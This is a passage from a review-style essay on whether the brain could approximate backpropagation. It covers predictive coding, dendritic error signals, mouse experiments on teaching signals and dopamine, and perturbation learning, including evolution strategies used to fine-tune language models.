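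Settling also takes time. Zahid and colleagues prove that current versions of predictive coding are slower than backpropagation on the same problem. Backpropagation makes a single backward pass, while predictive coding repeats much the same calculation at every settling step.

*Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (Oh, 2026) responds to this kind of objection by describing a chip with a separate processor for each neuron. The time for one update grows with the width n of a layer, whereas on a serial machine it grows with the number of connections, n². For layers of 1,000 neurons, that means thousands of clock cycles instead of about a million. But this speedup comes mainly from parallel hardware, which backpropagation can use too. Oh's version also changes the weights without waiting for the network to settle, so it no longer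 matches backpropagation exactly. Oh tested its learning only on five small simulated tasks.

For an animal, it matters more whether the network can settle before the world changes. Kerjan and colleagues found that the best number of settling steps was about equal to the number of layers. A ten-layer network would then need about ten steps, and to settle within the 100 ms or so of O'Reilly's outcome phase, it would have about 10 ms for each. A neuron firing 50 times a second averages half a spike in that time, so a brain would have to combine the signals of many neurons to get a reliable value. This would be demanding, but it doesn't rule the method out.

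In deep networks, the error also weakens as it travels from layer to layer. Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, added direct connections from the output error to selected hidden layers. This let them train networks of up to 128 layers, but only on images of digits and clothing, which are easy to classify.

### Errors in a neuron's branches

A neuron could also carry its ordinary signal and its error signal in different parts of the cell. The main excitatory neurons of the cortex have a cell body that receives input from earlier areas, and long branches called apical dendrites that receive input from later ones. In Galloni and colleagues' model, learning has four steps.

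1. During a stimulus, later neurons excite the apical dendrites. Nearby inhibitory neurons learn to cancel this excitation, so that the dendrites stay close to zero.
2. A teaching signal pushes the output neurons towards the correct answer.
3. Their new activity changes the excitation that reaches the dendrites of the layer below. The inhibition does not cancel the change, which remains as an error signal.
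4. This signal strengthens or weakens the synapses near the cell body. It also nudges the neuron's own activity, which passes the error to the next layer down.

Suppose the excitation is 5 and the inhibition cancels it exactly. If two output neurons change their activity by 0.5 and −0.3, and their backward connections have strengths of 2 and 1, the excitation rises to 5.7. The remaining 0.7 is the value that backpropagation would calculate.

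The match depends on the backward weights, and Galloni and colleagues propose a local way to learn them. The backward synapse changes in proportion to the product of the earlier neuron's activity and the change in the later neuron's activity. The forward synapse changes by nearly the same product, so the two strengths become more alike. Learning the backward weights this way worked better than leaving them random and fixed, although the match remained imperfect.

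For every 500 excitatory neurons in a hidden layer, the model needs 100 extra inhibitory neurons, 50 acting on the dendrites and 50 on the cell bodies. The synapses onto the dendrite-targeting neurons also have to change during training. When Galloni and colleagues kept them fixed, the cancellation failed, the updates matched the gradient poorly and the network classified images badly. The network also needed time to settle, so the researchers held each stimulus constant for 15 time steps before giving the teaching signal.

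Once an error reaches the dendrites, the exact rule at the synapse may matter less. Galloni and colleagues tried a rule modelled on behavioural timescale plasticity, in which a large electrical event in the dendrites alters synapses that were active within about five seconds of it. Some of the rule's changes had the opposite sign to backpropagation's, but the network did about as well as with a rule designed to follow the gradient. A rule that used only the neurons' activity, with no error signal, did worse, and its updates were almost at right angles to the gradient.

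Target propagation sends back desired activities instead of errors. Each layer learns an approximate inverse of the step that follows it and uses it to compute the activity that would have produced the right result. In the two-weight chain, the inverse of multiplying by 2 is dividing by 2, so a target output of 3 implies a hidden activity of 1.5. The hidden neuron's error is 0.5, whereas backpropagation gives 2. The error has the right sign but the wrong size, and with many neurons its direction generally differs too. The method avoids weight transport, but the brain would have to learn all the inverses, which is why *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* describes random feedback as much simpler.

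### Performance on harder tasks

For years, these methods worked only on toy problems. Boeshertz and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which direct feedback alignment did no better than chance on a set of photographs in 100 categories. Predictive coding had made more progress by 2025, when *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* reported near-backpropagation performance with 15 hidden layers on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images. Results on the full ImageNet came in 2026.

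| Method | Network | Accuracy | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random feedback (Boeshertz and colleagues) | AlexNet | 0.1% | 53.0% |
| Random feedback with Muon and normalisation (Boeshertz and colleagues) | AlexNet | 20.2% | 56.6% |
| Learned feedback (Lin and colleagues) | ResNet-32 | 61.3% | 69.2% |
| Learned feedback (Lin and colleagues) | ViT-Tiny | 66.3% | 73.6% |
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation (Kerjan and colleagues) | VGG10 | 66.2% | 67.7% |

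Chance accuracy is 0.1%, so plain random feedback learned nothing. The last row has the most impressive result, which refutes the claim that learning from small differences in activity cannot work on difficult images.

The methods that score highest also keep most of the information that a real synapse lacks, so their results do not show that a brain could do the same. The network that Kerjan and colleagues trained uses the forward weights to send its errors back, and its computer simulation has none of a brain's noise. Lin and colleagues divided each of their ImageNet networks into three blocks and still used backpropagation inside each block. When they split ResNet-32 into 16 blocks, it reached 50.5% on the photographs in 100 categories, compared with 68.0% for backpropagation. The model of Galloni and colleagues meets many more biological constraints, but they tested it only on handwritten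 digits and on sorting points that lie along spirals.

Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026), in *Local learning is all you need*, instead measured success by similarity to the human brain. They trained predictive coding networks on videos and blocked gradients from passing between levels. Across seven visual regions, the networks resembled human brain activity more closely than standard vision models in seven of 14 comparisons and were not significantly worse in any. They were worse than the standard models at recognising actions. A version of the same network trained with ordinary backpropagation also resembled the brain closely, so the similarity is weak evidence about which learning rule the brain uses.

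### O'Reilly's case and the replies to it

O'Reilly argues that a theory of learning in the neocortex must approximate an algorithm powerful enough for human-level intelligence, run on known brain circuits, and explain the chemistry at the synapse. O'Reilly's "deliberately provocative" conclusion is that only the temporal derivative model does all three.

Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, fails the first of these criteria. It can pick up regularities in the input, but O'Reilly sees no reason to think it can train a network of many layers. When Galloni and colleagues trained a network with Hebbian learning alone, its hidden neurons became highly selective, but the network classified digits poorly.

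O'Reilly argues that predictive coding and target propagation need separate sets of neurons for predictions, outcomes and errors, with separate pathways between them, and that cortical neurons are too interconnected for this. Moreover, in classic predictive coding only errors travel up to higher areas, but recordings show that those areas also represent the stimulus itself.

Gütlin and colleagues provide some support for the last point. Their networks resembled the higher visual areas much less when made to subtract the prediction from the signal passing upwards. But their main network, which passes a full representation upwards, also learns from prediction errors. The result is therefore evidence against the brain sending only the errors upwards, but the brain could still calculate them.

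Advocates of explicit errors can also dispute the anatomy. Zahid and colleagues criticize predictive coding as a substitute for backpropagation, but they say its proposed circuit corresponds closely to the standard wiring of the cortex. The dendritic model needs no separate excitatory neurons for errors, because the same neuron carries the stimulus in its cell body and the error in its dendrites. Galloni and colleagues' theory also has a chemical and cellular basis, since it relies on known dendritic events and a known form of plasticity. O'Reilly accepts that this plasticity exists but thinks it quickly and often temporarily adjusts output neurons, while the temporal derivative rule slowly builds the representations those neurons use.

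O'Reilly's proposal meets the computational criterion less well than it first appears, because no local approximation has yet matched backpropagation at the largest scale. O'Reilly cites simulations with spiking neurons on a range of cognitive tasks. The ImageNet result from Kerjan and colleagues supports the general idea that changes in activity can carry errors, but it used nudging, which worked better in their experiments than O'Reilly's clamping.

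O'Reilly's model is most specific on the chemical criterion. The difference in speed it proposes between CaMKII and DAPK1 is a hypothesis, but experiments on brain slices agree with the pattern of strengthening and weakening that it predicts. This gives the model an advantage over theories that leave the chemistry open. It is weaker support for the word "only", since a rival may lack a chemical account simply because nobody has worked one out.

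The theories make different experimental predictions. If O'Reilly is right, the error should appear as a rise or fall in the activity of ordinary neurons within a cycle of about 200 ms. Classic predictive coding implies that some neurons signal mainly errors. In the dendritic model, the error should appear in the apical dendrites, and the inhibitory neurons that act on those dendrites should change what they respond to as the animal learns.

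## Experiments on teaching signals in the cortex

If error signals arrive in a neuron's dendrites, experimenters should be able to record them there, but it is hard to know which signal to look for. A backpropagated error is positive for neurons that should become more active and negative for those that should become less active, and in ordinary behaviour nobody knows which neurons belong to which group. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences quotes Valerio Francioni, a neuroscientist who worked on the problem there, comparing it to learning the piano. Recordings from a learner's brain would show changes that accompany better playing, but not which neurons to activate to improve the playing.

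A brain-computer interface gets around this problem, because the experimenter writes the rule that turns neural activity into reward.

### A picture controlled by ten neurons

In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained six mice to rotate a striped pattern on a screen using only eight or ten neurons per mouse. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, but the numbers given for it here are from the 2025 preprint. The neurons were in the retrosplenial cortex, towards the back of the brain, and contained a protein that glows when a neuron is active. The researchers chose neurons with clear signals and divided them at random into two equal groups, P+ and P−.

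A computer subtracted the average activity of the P− group from that of the P+ group. The larger the difference, the closer the stripes came to horizontal. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds received a drop of sugar water. The researchers set the target so that a mouse would reach it by chance in about half the trials.

With five neurons in each group, the error is

error = target − (sum of P+ activity)/5 + (sum of P− activity)/5

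Raising the activity of one P+ neuron by 1 unit directly lowers the error by 0.2, and the same change in one P− neuron directly raises the error by 0.2. Neurons also influence one another, so these are not the only effects, but the experimenter knows the signs of the direct effects in advance. A scalar teaching signal would be the same in both groups, whereas a vector signal suited to the task would have opposite signs in the two groups.

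The mice earned a reward on 63% of trials in the first eight days and on 80% in days 9 to 14. They improved mainly by making the P− neurons less active, while the P+ neurons stayed about as active as before. The two groups were intermingled and equally active at the start, so the mice could not have solved the task through a general change in arousal.

### Opposite signals in the two groups

Francioni and colleagues recorded each neuron in two places, near the cell body and far up the apical dendrite. When a neuron is active, the signal usually rises in both places, so most of the dendrite's signal repeats the cell body's. To isolate the remainder, the researchers fitted a line that predicts the size of the dendritic signal from the size of the cell body's. The residual is the actual dendritic signal minus this prediction, so if the line predicts 1 and the actual signal is 1.3, the residual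 is +0.3.

Experiments on brain slices had shown that current entering through the dendrite makes the dendritic signal relatively larger. A positive residual therefore suggests extra input to the dendrite. Anaesthesia, which reduces input from higher brain areas, lowered the residuals.

The average residuals during the task, in standard deviations, were as follows.

| | P+ neurons | P− neurons |
|---|---|---|
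| Error falling | 0.005 | −0.14 |
| Error rising | −0.10 | 0.05 |

The dendritic signal was relatively strong in P+ neurons and weak in P− neurons when the error was falling, and the pattern reversed when the error was rising. This difference remained when the researchers compared only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both conditions, so it does not simply reflect P+ neurons firing more as the mouse approached the target.

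The differences are small, at about 0.15 standard deviations. The statistical test also used 292 measurements from P+ neurons, but six mice could have had at most 30 such neurons, so the test must have included the same cells on several days. All six mice showed the pattern, which is more convincing because it would happen by chance only 1 time in 64.

The residuals also contained information about reward. A program that combined the residuals of many neurons could tell rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63% accuracy in the two seconds after the outcome, and could identify successful trials with 57% accuracy in the two seconds before it. It scored 52% and 49% on shuffled data. A single neuron would have less information than the program, but a noisy signal can still guide learning if its errors average out over many trials.

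### Blocking the signal, and what it might be for

In a second group of mice, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory neurons that suppress the apical dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared and the mice did not learn. They succeeded on 51% of trials in the first eight days and 56% in days 9 to 14, and neither figure was significantly above chance.

This is evidence that learning needs the dendrites, but the light also reduced the rate of activity near the cell bodies by about 79%. Francioni and colleagues recalculated the target with the light on, so the mice still had an even chance of reward. Still, a patch of cortex that had lost most of its activity might fail to learn for reasons unrelated to error signals. It would be more convincing to reverse the dendritic signal in a few chosen neurons and see whether they learned to change their activity in the wrong direction.

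The signal also differs from the one in backpropagation because it tracks the change in the error rather than the error itself. Until a mouse reaches the target, the difference between the two groups is too small, so backpropagation would give every P+ neuron a positive error and every P− neuron a negative one, whichever way the stripes were turning. But the dendritic signals switched when the stripes turned away from the target. If a stronger dendritic signal makes a neuron more active in future, the switched signals would push both groups in the wrong direction.

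The signals may therefore help control the neurons from moment to moment, without changing any synapses. Francioni and colleagues leave this question open. They found that the signs of the signals predicted how each group's activity changed over the two weeks, but they did not measure synaptic strength. They also suggest that the signals might fit target propagation, in which each neuron receives a desired activity instead of an error.

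The experiment weakens the claim, part of the information premise, that feedback cannot be specific to each neuron. It provides less evidence about how precise the feedback is, because every P+ neuron had the same direct effect on the error. The experiment could therefore test the sign of the signal but not whether its size matches the slope. An interface that gave some neurons five times as much influence as others could test both.

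The neurons that controlled the stripes were the task's output neurons, which are the easy case for credit assignment. Neurons that affect the outcome only through other neurons are the harder case. Some evidence on these comes from nearby cells that did not control the stripes but whose activity was correlated with that of one of the two groups. Their dendrites showed the same pattern as that group's. These cells may have contributed to the outcome indirectly, or the signal may follow correlated activity even in cells that have no effect on the outcome.

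### Synapses that respond to a change in activity

An error signal that changes a neuron's activity can produce learning only if the neuron's synapses detect the change, as they do in the temporal derivative model. In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) tested whether synapses do this, using hippocampal slices from mice 16 to 18 days old. The researchers include O'Reilly, who developed the model.

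The researchers stimulated the fibres leading to a neuron at 25 or 50 pulses a second (Hz) while injecting a low or high current into the neuron. Each level lasted 100 ms and was followed by another 100 ms at the same level or the other one. After ten repetitions, they waited half an hour and measured how strongly the neuron responded to a test pulse.

Under the contrastive learning rule, if both neurons' firing rates rise from 25 to 50 Hz, the synapse should change in proportion to 50 × 50 − 25 × 25 = 1,875. A simple Hebbian rule would add the two products instead. The last column of the table gives the synapse's measured strength as a percentage of its starting value, with the standard error.

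| Activity | Temporal derivative rule | Hebbian rule | Measured strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Hz, then 50 Hz | 1,875 | 3,125 | 142 ± 15% |
| 50 Hz, then 25 Hz | −1,875 | 3,125 | 73 ± 10% |
| 25 Hz throughout | 0 | 1,250 | 112 ± 15% |
| 50 Hz throughout | 0 | 5,000 | 109 ± 8% |

Rising activity strengthened the synapses and falling activity weakened them, although the total amount of activity was the same. Constant activity had no significant effect, even at the higher rate, where the Hebbian rule predicts the most strengthening.

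The constant conditions provide evidence that synapses responded to more than the last 100 ms of activity. A response to the last 100 ms alone would explain why synapses strengthened after a rise and weakened after a fall, but not why they ended up 33 percentage points stronger after a rise than after constant activity at 50 Hz, and 39 points weaker after a fall than after constant activity at 25 Hz. Each of these differences is only about twice its standard error, and each condition included just 11 to 18 cells, so the experiment needs repeating with more cells.

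This result weakens the objection that a synapse cannot keep a record of one state to compare with the next. It does not show that the brain produces the right changes in activity, because the experimenters imposed the changes. They also always changed both neurons together. An error signal would often change only the receiving neuron's activity, and the change might be much smaller than a doubling.

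O'Reilly treats the experiment as direct support for a theory of the neocortex, but the synapses came from the hippocampus, a different structure, and from very young animals. Jang and colleagues also did not test the proposed competition between CaMKII and DAPK1.

### Learning to control a single neuron

In the next experiment, mice had to increase the activity of one neuron among hundreds in the motor cortex. Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, linked this neuron to a motor that moved a water spout towards the mouse. The mouse could feel the spout approaching with its whiskers and had ten seconds to bring it within reach. The researchers usually recorded about 480 neurons at once, and they chose a new controlling neuron each day.

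By the 40th trial, after about eight minutes, the success rate had risen by 23 percentage points. The controlling neuron's average response had more than doubled, while most other neurons changed little, so the mice did not succeed just by making the whole area more active.

We would expect a precise teaching signal to produce this fast, selective change, but other explanations are possible. The neurons the researchers chose were typically already more active than 97% of those recorded. Such a neuron often moves the spout by chance, which gives the mouse frequent feedback. Most mice also had several sessions, so after the first they already knew how the task worked and only had to find the new neuron.

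Daie and colleagues tested whether connections within the motor cortex had changed by using light to activate small groups of neurons and measuring how nearby neurons responded. They repeated this with the same groups at the end of consecutive days. When the activity of two sets of neurons became more closely correlated during learning, the influence of one on the other tended to grow. In simulated networks, this happened when learning changed connections within the motor cortex, but not when it changed only the inputs from other areas.

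The relationship was reliable but very weak, with a correlation of 0.06. Changes in shared activity accounted for only about 0.4% of the variation in the measured changes in influence. A day also passed between the two measurements, so they cannot show that the connections changed during the first 40 trials.

Daie and colleagues found that the changes in connections were concentrated among preparatory neurons, which were active before the trial began. They had expected the largest changes between neurons active just before the reward, when the controlling neuron was most active. In a simple model of the circuit, strengthening the connections between preparatory neurons increased their activity, which then drove the controlling neuron more strongly.

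The brain may have changed these connections because they had a large effect on the outcome, which would mean it had solved the harder form of credit assignment. Or the preparatory neurons may be more plastic than others, perhaps because they receive more of some chemical signal. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. The study's simulated networks, trained by backpropagation through time, also learned within tens of trials, but this shows only that gradient descent could produce such learning. The study weakens the claim that local circuits cannot make useful changes quickly, but does not show what information guides those changes.

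### Dopamine signals that depend on what a mouse has learned

The usual alternative to neuron-specific errors is a reward signal carried by dopamine. Mark Harnett, who led the MIT team, says that with such chemicals "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal". Recordings from the striatum, a deep structure that receives signals from the cortex and helps select actions, suggest this description is too simple.

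In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained 40 mice to turn a wheel according to whether a pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen. Thirty of them reached 70% accuracy, after a median of 3,376 trials over 19 days. Some learned to use both patterns. Others used only one, such as the pattern on the right, and made the opposite choice whenever it was absent. Both strategies can work equally well, because no trial shows more than one pattern.

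Suppose a mouse that uses only the right-hand pattern is correct on 80% of trials when the pattern is on the left. If a reward counts as 1, the ordinary reward prediction error for each reward on those trials would be 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. But dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum responded much more strongly to rewards after the left-hand pattern than to rewards after the right-hand one, even when accuracy on the two sides was equal. The response was closer to 1 − 0 = 1, as if the prediction included only patterns that the mouse had learned to use. Dopamine in a neighbouring part of the striatum hardly responded to rewards.

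The researchers then suppressed dopamine release in five mice throughout training, and these mice stayed near 50% accuracy. In trained mice that relied on one pattern, the researchers triggered dopamine release after wrong choices. This made the mice less accurate when that pattern appeared but not when the other did. Extra water after wrong choices affected both kinds of trial, so dopamine in this area does not have the same effect as reward itself.

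Liebana and colleagues reproduced these results with a small artificial network that learned by gradient descent. The network had two layers of adjustable weights. The second layer had separate pathways for the patterns and for everything that stayed the same from trial to trial, and each pathway learned from its own prediction error. The first layer learned from the error of the combined prediction.

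The two layers help to explain why the mice stayed at chance for so long before improving. In the simplest case, a network predicts reward by multiplying two weights, w₁ and w₂. If the correct prediction is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the slope for w₁ is

−(1 − w₁w₂) × w₂

The slope is about −0.1 when both weights are 0.1 and about −0.36 when both are 0.7, even though the error has roughly halved by then. Learning is slow at first because each weight has little effect until the other has grown. A network with one layer of weights did not show the initial delay or the one-sided strategies.

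These results weaken the assumption that a reward signal must be the same everywhere, but they do not show that dopamine provides a separate error for each neuron. In the model, errors need to differ only between pathways. Learning in the model's first layer also requires solving the weight transport problem, and the recordings do not show how the cortex could do this.

The evidence for gradient descent itself is also indirect. Liebana and colleagues acknowledge that other learning rules might explain some of their data. A version of their model with a single shared error also reproduced the mice's behaviour, and only the experiments that triggered dopamine release or gave extra water distinguished the two versions. The team did not record dopamine in the frontal cortex, and Kim, Kim and Kim (2025) note in *Dopamine as a teaching signal* that other regions with dopamine inputs have yet to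 be explored.

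## How slow learning becomes with one shared reward signal

Recordings from the cortex suggest that some teaching signals differ between neurons, but nobody has shown that every neuron gets its own error. The case against gradient descent is strongest if the only feedback is a single number, such as reward, that reaches all synapses alike. Even then, a brain could follow the gradient by perturbation learning. Whether an animal has enough time to learn this way depends on how many trials it needs.

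### Learning from random changes

In weight perturbation, the network does a task once with its ordinary weights and once with a small random change to every weight. The weights then move in the direction of that change if it lowered the loss, and in the opposite direction if it raised the loss. The size of the move is proportional to the difference in loss between the two runs.

Let g be the gradient, v a list of random numbers with one for each weight, and σ a small number that sets the scale of the changes. The estimate of the gradient is

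[L(θ + σv) − L(θ)] / σ × v ≈ (g·v) v

where g·v is the sum of each slope multiplied by its random number. A synapse needs to know only its own random number and the change in the loss.

Suppose the gradient is (3, 1) and each random number is either 1 or −1. If v is (1, 1), then g·v is 4 and the estimate is (4, 4). If v is (1, −1), then g·v is 2 and the estimate is (2, −2), which has the wrong sign for the second weight. The other two possibilities give the same two estimates, so the average is (3, 1) and the estimate is unbiased. But each weight's estimate also depends on the other weight's gradient.

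### Why more weights make learning slower

The mixing gets worse as the number of weights, N, increases. Suppose the random numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and choose axes so that the first one points along the gradient. The squared size of the estimate is then

|g|² v₁² (v₁² + v₂² + … + v_N²)

The average of v₁⁴ is 3, and the average of v₁² times the square of any of the other N − 1 random numbers is 1, so the average squared size is (N + 2)|g|².

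If the loss has the same curvature c in every direction, a step of size α changes it on average by

−α|g|² + ½α²c(N + 2)|g|²

The first term is the progress and the second is the loss added by overshooting. The best step size is 1/[c(N + 2)], compared with 1/c for the exact gradient, and each step lowers the loss by 1/(N + 2) as much. For a network with 79,000 weights, learning is about 79,000 times slower.

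### Perturbing neurons instead of synapses

A brain could make fewer random changes by perturbing the activity of neurons instead of individual synapses. In this method, called node perturbation, each synapse changes according to the noise in its receiving neuron, the activity arriving from its sending neuron, and the change in the loss. The digit network with 100 hidden units then needs 110 random numbers, one for each hidden or output unit, instead of about 79,000.

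Fiete (2003), in *Learning and coding in biological neural networks*, cites a comparison of learning speeds in linear networks with a single layer of weights. At best, node perturbation was slower than backpropagation by a factor equal to the number of outputs, and weight perturbation was slower than node perturbation by a factor equal to the number of inputs. With 784 inputs and 10 outputs, node perturbation would be 10 times slower than backpropagation, and weight perturbation would be 7,840 times slower than backpropagation.

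Node perturbation can lose its advantage over weight perturbation in tasks that unfold over time. It draws new noise at every time step, so a 200-step trial uses 200 random numbers per neuron, while weight perturbation can keep the same weight changes throughout. Züge and colleagues found weight perturbation as good as node perturbation, or better, under some such conditions, according to *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026).

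Node perturbation also seems to require each neuron to distinguish its own noise from its ordinary activity. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) describes a version that does not need to measure the noise directly. The paper's improved methods learned orders of magnitude faster than standard node perturbation and in some settings rivalled backpropagation.

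### How long the digits take

Inoue's experiments show how slowly weight perturbation can learn. With one loss comparison per image, a network with 100 hidden units reached about 63% accuracy after 50,000 updates, while backpropagation reached about 95%. When the comparisons were averaged over 1,000 images, weight perturbation reached about 92% and backpropagation about 98%.

The gap nearly closed with much longer training. After 450,000 updates, each based on 4,000 images, weight perturbation reached about 96.8% accuracy. Backpropagation had peaked early in its training at 97.5 to 98%. So a single shared number can train a network almost as well as exact slopes, at least on an easy task.

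But those updates add up to 1.8 billion image presentations, which would take 57 years at one image per second, not counting the second pass that each comparison requires. Deeper networks did worse. One with five hidden layers learned for a while and then collapsed when each update used 4,000 images. It reached about 93% when each update used 10,000.

### Only some directions matter

The calculation of N + 2 assumes that the loss curves equally in all directions. In many tasks it curves steeply in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. A random step in a flat direction does little harm, so the learner can take larger steps.

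Let H be the curvature matrix, which contains the loss's curvature in every direction. Its trace, tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures in N independent directions, and its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the curvature in the steepest one. The average overshoot from a perturbation step is

½α²[|g|² tr(H) + 2gᵀHg]

The last term, gᵀHg, is the curvature along the gradient multiplied by |g|², so it cannot exceed λ|g|². The overshoot is therefore at most

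½α²λ(r + 2)|g|², where r = tr(H)/λ

The number r is the effective rank of the curvature. It replaces N in the earlier formula, so the safe step size is 1/[λ(r + 2)] instead of 1/[λ(N + 2)].

If a network has 1,000 weights and its loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction, the effective rank is 1,000, and each step removes on average 1/1,002 of the loss. Reducing the loss to 1% of its starting value then takes about 4,600 steps. If instead the curvature is 1 in ten directions and zero in the other 990, the effective rank is 10, each step removes on average 1/12 of the loss, and the same reduction takes about 53 steps. Gradient descent with the exact gradient would take only one step in either case, because the curvature is equal in every direction that affects the loss.

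The estimate of the gradient is no more accurate in the second case. Its squared size is still 1,002 times that of the true gradient, but most of the error is in directions that don't affect the loss. With the larger step size, a typical update is about 2.6 times as long as the best step along the exact gradient. Most of that movement doesn't reduce the loss, but it may still use energy.

Fiete tested the effect of uneven curvature in simulations with 200 weights. In one simulation, ten directions supplied 90% of the total curvature, which gives an effective rank of about 11. The loss fell to 12% of its starting value roughly ten times faster than when curvature was equal in all directions. Learning then slowed sharply, because the remaining loss was in the flatter directions. A low effective rank therefore speeds up early learning but doesn't guarantee that the learner will soon master the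 whole task.

Adding synapses does not necessarily raise the effective rank. Fiete analysed 5,000 images of handwritten digits and found that 40 of the 784 directions accounted for about 80% of the variation. In a simple linear network, that variation determines the curvature. Halving the height and width of each image in a set of 7s cut the number of inputs to a quarter but hardly changed the number of important directions.

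Fiete also applied the idea to young zebra finches, which learn to copy an adult's song. In a simplified model of the circuit, learning time depended on how many vocal outputs the bird had to control, not on how many synapses were adjustable. With eight outputs, the error would fall to 1% in about 44 repetitions. But that model had only one layer of adjustable synapses. In the fuller simulation, separate reward neurons gave feedback on different moments of the song, which is much more feedback than one number per performance.

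### Noise from the timing of spikes

Schmidt-Hieber shows that spike timing could provide the random variation that perturbation learning needs. In his model, a spike arrives at a random time between two spikes of the receiving neuron, which has the same effect on the output as multiplying the synapse's weight by a random factor. The change in the synapse depends on the same timing, so the synapse needs no separate record of the perturbation.

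An animal cannot usually repeat a moment with slightly different synapses, so Schmidt-Hieber's rule compares the loss on each trial with the loss on the previous one. The two trials may involve different stimuli, which adds noise to the updates but doesn't bias their average. Schmidt-Hieber notes that the variance often grows with the square of the number of weights for methods that use only one evaluation of the loss at a time.

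Schmidt-Hieber treats such learning as zero-order optimisation, which uses values of the loss but never its slope. According to one mathematical result he cites, the error remaining after k trials is proportional to √(d/k) for d weights, and no zero-order method can do better in general. The number of trials needed to reach a given accuracy is therefore proportional to d. He leaves open whether his own rule slows down at the same rate, and says that the efficiency of real brains has yet to be reconciled with the slowness of these methods.

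Later results for related methods do not settle the question. Inoue proves that a learner can follow a path of gradient descent as closely as desired by averaging enough perturbations at every step, but this could take far more trials than an animal has. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that perturbation estimates approach the true gradient in large networks if the change to each weight shrinks faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of weights. With a million weights, that means changes well below a thousandth of a unit. Their effect on reward could easily be too small to detect amid the other variation in reward between trials.

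### Training language models without backpropagation

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), Malladi, Gao and colleagues tested this at a much larger scale by fine-tuning existing language models with up to 66 billion weights, using one random direction per step. For a model with 13 billion weights, the best version of their method came within one percentage point of backpropagation, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. It used 20,000 steps, 32 times as many as the 625 used by backpropagation. The simple formula predicts 13 billion times as many.

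Malladi and colleagues attribute this to low effective rank, and prove that under this assumption the slowdown does not depend on the number of weights. They did not measure the effective rank, because that would take too much computation for a large model. The method also worked only with prompts that made the new task resemble the model's original training. The model had already learned language through backpropagation, so the perturbations only had to adapt that knowledge.

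Evolution strategies test many randomly perturbed copies of a network and then move the weights towards the changes that scored best. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used 30 copies per update to fine-tune seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The task was to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression with a target value. One model with 7 billion weights improved from 31% to 67% accuracy, while standard reinforcement learning methods reached at most 55%. In most cases evolution strategies matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many evaluations.

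This is good evidence that random search can work with billions of weights. It is weaker evidence about how much learning suffers without exact slopes, because the reinforcement learning methods also had only a score for each complete answer, although they used backpropagation to adjust the weights. Qiu and colleagues suggest that 30 copies may be enough because adapting a pretrained model involves few important directions.

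A shared score also has an advantage when success depends on several separate actions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies to train a model on a score that compares its answer to a question with its separate answer about whether it knows. Standard backpropagation treats the two as independent inputs, so it gives no gradient for the relationship between them.

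Training from scratch needs far more copies. Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies to train a small language model, with up to 1,048,576 perturbed copies per update. Its loss was 3.40 bits per byte, slightly better than the 3.58 of a model of similar size trained by plain backpropagation. The two models had different designs, so this does not show that evolution strategies learn better. The largest run used about 180 times as much computing time as backpropagation. With only two perturbed copies per update, the model did much worse.

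| | Starting point | Size of network | Versions tested per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malladi and colleagues | Pretrained | Up to 66 billion weights | 2 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Pretrained | 0.5 to 8 billion weights | 30 |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Untrained | 6 layers, each 256 units wide | Up to 1,048,576 |
| Inoue | Untrained | 79,000 weights | 2 |

An animal has only one brain, so it must test perturbations one after another. At one test per second, a single update that used 1,048,576 tests would take about 12 days. Averaging n perturbations reduces the estimate's squared size from N + 2 to (N + n + 1)/n times that of the true gradient. This allows larger steps, but the total number of tests stays about the same or rises. Computers can run the tests at the same time on copies of a network and give every copy the same examples.

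Malladi and colleagues' result is the most relevant to animals because their method tested only two versions per step. It suggests that a shared reward could adjust a brain that is already well organised, but it doesn't explain how the brain became organised. That might depend on evolution, on learning to predict sensory input, or on error signals specific to each neuron.

### When extra synapses help

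Raman and O'Leary (2018), in *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*, found that extra synapses can speed up learning, even when a task involves few important directions. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate a small fixed network, so each could in principle learn the task perfectly. All received the same imperfect version of the gradient. Larger networks learned faster and ended with lower error.

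This is because the total error in the learning signal was the same for every network. A random change of fixed total length raises the loss in proportion to tr(H)/N, the average curvature. Redundant synapses spread the change over more directions, so it raises the loss less relative to the progress made along the gradient.

The result reversed when each synapse also had its own random fluctuations, as real synapses do because their molecules are constantly being replaced. The total of this noise grows with the number of synapses. Adding synapses helped at first by diluting errors in the learning signal, but beyond a certain size the networks learned more slowly and ended with higher error. In Raman and O'Leary's approximation, if errors in the learning signal are large, doubling the noise in each synapse reduces the best number of synapses by about three quarters.

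These findings don't solve the slowness of perturbation learning, because Raman and O'Leary kept the total error in the learning signal constant as the network grew. In perturbation learning, that error grows with the number of weights. Their result applies better to a brain that receives a reasonably accurate error signal from elsewhere, and for such a brain the number of synapses is a poor measure of how hard a task is to learn.

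### More synapses than seconds

A well-known argument nevertheless relies on that count. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and 80 years is about 2.5 billion seconds, which gives about 40,000 synapses per second of life. One reward per second would not provide enough information to set each synapse separately.

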